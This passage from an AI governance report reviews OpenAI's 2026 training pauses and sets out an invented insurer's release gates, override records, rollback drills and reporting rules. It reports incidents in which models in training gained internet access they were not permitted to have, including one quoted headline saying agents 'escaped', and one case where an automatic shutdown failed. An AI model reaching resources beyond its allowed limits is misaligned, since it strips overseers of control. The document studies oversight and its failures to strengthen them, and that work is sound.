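The test in India shows two weaknesses in the arrangement. Microsoft was able to start the test without the board's approval, so the approval requirement depended on Microsoft's staff remembering or choosing to ask. The board's later approval came too late to protect the people who had already used the model. Neither company published evaluation results for the test, and these events don't show that the model harmed anyone in India.

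The trial's small size may explain part of what happened, since engineers run small trials all the time and may not think of them as releases. At the invented insurer, showing a new version to 5% of customers exposes about ten people a day to it, so the rule has to mention trials explicitly. The insurer can also enforce the rule in software by having the system that routes conversations send customers only to versions on an approved list.

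### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Both pauses followed incidents in which models in training or testing gained internet access they weren't supposed to have.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, beginning in late July | September 20 to October 1 |
| When OpenAI announced it | August 18, after it had ended | September 25, while it was under way |
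| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The affected training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| What stayed stopped afterwards | The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Live internet access during frontier training |
| Named person who ordered it | None | None |

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research systems from doing work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under tighter controls. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the new environments. The largest planned training run remained on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones.

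In its August announcement, OpenAI used "we" throughout and didn't say who had ordered the pause or what part company leadership or the board's safety committee had played. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an executive chose to pause or the committee insisted.

OpenAI also described a new emergency rule. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and nobody has to wait for an executive. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

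The rule was soon tested in the September incident. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the teams had 30 minutes to dismiss the alert, they should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. The company needed a working stop mechanism and a person ready to use it when the automatic one failed, rather than faster detection.

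The 35-second limit of OpenAI's central stop system would cover only part of such a delay. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the clock starts when somebody decides to intervene, so the limit excludes the time needed to notice an alert, wake the right people and agree on what the alert means. A drill should therefore measure the full time from the alert to the stop.

In the second pause, OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause other work. In a statement quoted by Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption had failed. Because the company had written both assumptions down, it could identify which part of its argument no longer held.

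It was not entirely clear how far the pause went. The company's statement covered the use of its most capable models with tools, "defined broadly". But Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which would include use without tools (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A halt order should list what has stopped, because staff who have to guess may keep running something that should be off.

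OpenAI set two conditions for resuming work. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The second condition requires an activity rather than a result, so a company could find serious problems and still meet it as written. A stronger version would have specified what the testers had to fail to do, and for how long.

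OpenAI recorded in November that the pause had ended on October 1. On October 23, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new safeguards. The company had moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart the same day. The public therefore couldn't examine the detailed case for resuming until about three weeks after work had restarted.

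Kahn saw the September incident as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient, which is reasonable given that OpenAI admitted a gap in its controls. But the company stopped more work the second time and announced the pause before it was over. On September 28, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company follows this, it will have to justify each restart in writing, even after pauses it doesn't make public.

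### The allegation about missing risk assessments

Between the two pauses, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own published rules and of violating California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

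In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. The Midas Project was particularly concerned about loss of control because OpenAI's models had recently been acting outside their permitted limits.

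OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its separate Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and said the governance framework explains how its practices meet particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and had publicly rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. The governance framework describes the two documents as complementary, which gives this reply some support.

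The reply is weakest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category, so an evaluation under the framework wouldn't cover it. OpenAI may have assessed the risk without publishing a tier, which may or may not satisfy the law. The accusation comes from a watchdog and is not a finding by the state. Penalties for three violations could total up to $3 million.

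A checklist could have exposed the problem before each release, because someone would have had to fill in four tiers, explain in writing why they were missing, or change the framework. For its own releases, the insurer can treat a missing assessment as a failed gate. A decision by the product head to go ahead without the assessment is then an override and needs the same paperwork as any other.

### An override at the insurer

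Suppose the invented insurer tests another version of its assistant. The overall pass rate rises from 90% to 90.8%, but on 300 questions from customers writing in a second language it falls from 90% to 80%. The old version does better on 36 of these questions and the new one on six, so the true fall is plausibly between 6.6 and 13.4 points. The whole range is above the insurer's five-point limit, so the gate stops the release.

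The new version's extra failures are confusing replies that neither make false statements about cover nor leak data, so the chief risk officer can only advise. The officer objects, but the product head wants to go ahead because the current version cuts off about six long conversations a day and the new one doesn't.

The insurer allows overrides of this kind, but requires a second signature from the chief operating officer. Otherwise the product head could cancel any limit that got in the way. The three discuss it and agree to release the new version only to customers whose records show that they write in their first language. The chief risk officer still objects, because those records are sometimes wrong. The decision record looks like this:

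| Entry | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Failed condition | A 10-point fall for second-language customers, against a limit of 5 |
| Reason for the override | The current version cuts off about six long conversations a day |
| Objection | The chief risk officer expects some second-language customers to receive the new version by mistake |
| Signatures | The product head and the chief operating officer, by name |
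| Assumption to watch | At most one second-language customer in five receives the new version |
| Expiry | After 14 days, the old version returns automatically |
| Early stop | The assumption fails, or anyone finds a leak of personal data |

The written reason lets others check whether the override makes sense. About 20 customers a day write in a second language. If four of them receive the new version each day and it fails them 10 percentage points more often, they will get about six extra bad replies in two weeks. The new version would prevent about 84 interrupted conversations in the same period. The override therefore looks reasonable, even though stopping the release at the gate was correct. If the records turn out to be wrong for half of these customers, the calculation changes and the override ends early.

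Named signatures matter because they show whom to ask about a decision later. They may also make people too cautious, since their names will be on any override that goes wrong. The insurer can reduce that fear by recording refusals in the same way, so that if a blocked release would have fixed a serious fault, the record shows who blocked it and why. After a few years, the insurer could count how often its objectors had been right, which nobody can do from the public cases.

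Without an expiry date, a temporary exception easily becomes permanent. It could also lower the standard for later releases, because if the new version became the baseline, the next one would only have to match its 80% pass rate for second-language customers. The insurer should keep comparing results for that group with the last version that passed. The product head may renew the override once, but a second renewal needs the board's approval.

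### Rehearsing the rollback

Going back to an old version can be hard. The supplier may have retired the old model, someone may have rewritten the prompt for the new one, or the old version may lack this month's policy terms. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to safely restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but it reduced the problem on the first night by changing the system prompt. A team may therefore need both a quick way to limit the harm and a slower way to remove the cause.

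The insurer practises switching back to the old version every month at a quiet time. The evaluation lead sends the duty manager an unannounced test alert, and the timed drill ends when test questions confirm that the old version is answering correctly. For one drill in three, the lead disables the automatic switch so the manager has to switch by hand. If switching takes ten minutes, one or two customers are likely to reach the faulty version, compared with about 200 if it takes a day.

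The drill should also include the deputy, because a fault may occur while the duty manager is on holiday. It should test a complete stop, with every customer going to the call centre, in case the old version has the same fault.

### Conditions for restart

Suppose the override ends early because more second-language customers are receiving the new version than expected. The engineers change the prompt and report that the replies are now clear. Before they began, the evaluation lead had written down what they would have to show. On 300 new questions, the whole plausible range for the fall must be below five points. If the old and repaired versions get different verdicts on 30 of those questions, the margin is about three points either way, so the observed fall would have to be less than two points.

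The questions have to be new because the engineers have seen the old ones and may have fixed only the failures those exposed. Barez made the same point about frontier models in his comments on GPT-6.1 Astra. Training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so developers need evidence beyond those tests. Someone other than the engineers who made the fix should score the answers.

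The insurer then restarts in steps, beginning with a few second-language customers who have agreed to try the assistant with a human agent available. Each step has its own condition for continuing. If the repaired version fails the test, the engineers have to identify what went wrong and change something before the lead reruns it.

### Protected reporting

All of this depends on honest records. During the dispute, the product head might ask an evaluator to leave out a few "unfair" questions. If the evaluation lead had already agreed to the request and were the only person the evaluator could complain to, the evaluator would be in a difficult position.

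Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which provides for anonymous reports, is a useful model. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised a noncompliance procedure that would protect reporters from retaliation and require the company to investigate. It ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The Indian test shows why such agreements matter. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign one, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back shares that former employees had earned and wouldn't do so. But someone who believed the threat and signed might never have spoken to a newspaper.

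Anonymity offers less protection at the insurer than at a large company. The insurer has six evaluators, and perhaps only two of them score second-language replies, so the product head could easily guess who had complained. The insurer therefore needs to forbid retaliation explicitly and have someone outside the product department approve any change to a reporter's pay, duties or contract in the year after the report. Reports go to the chief risk officer, or to a named board member if they concern the officer. The recipient has five working days to tell the reporter what will happen next. If the report concerns the evidence for a pending release, the release waits until someone has checked the original scores.
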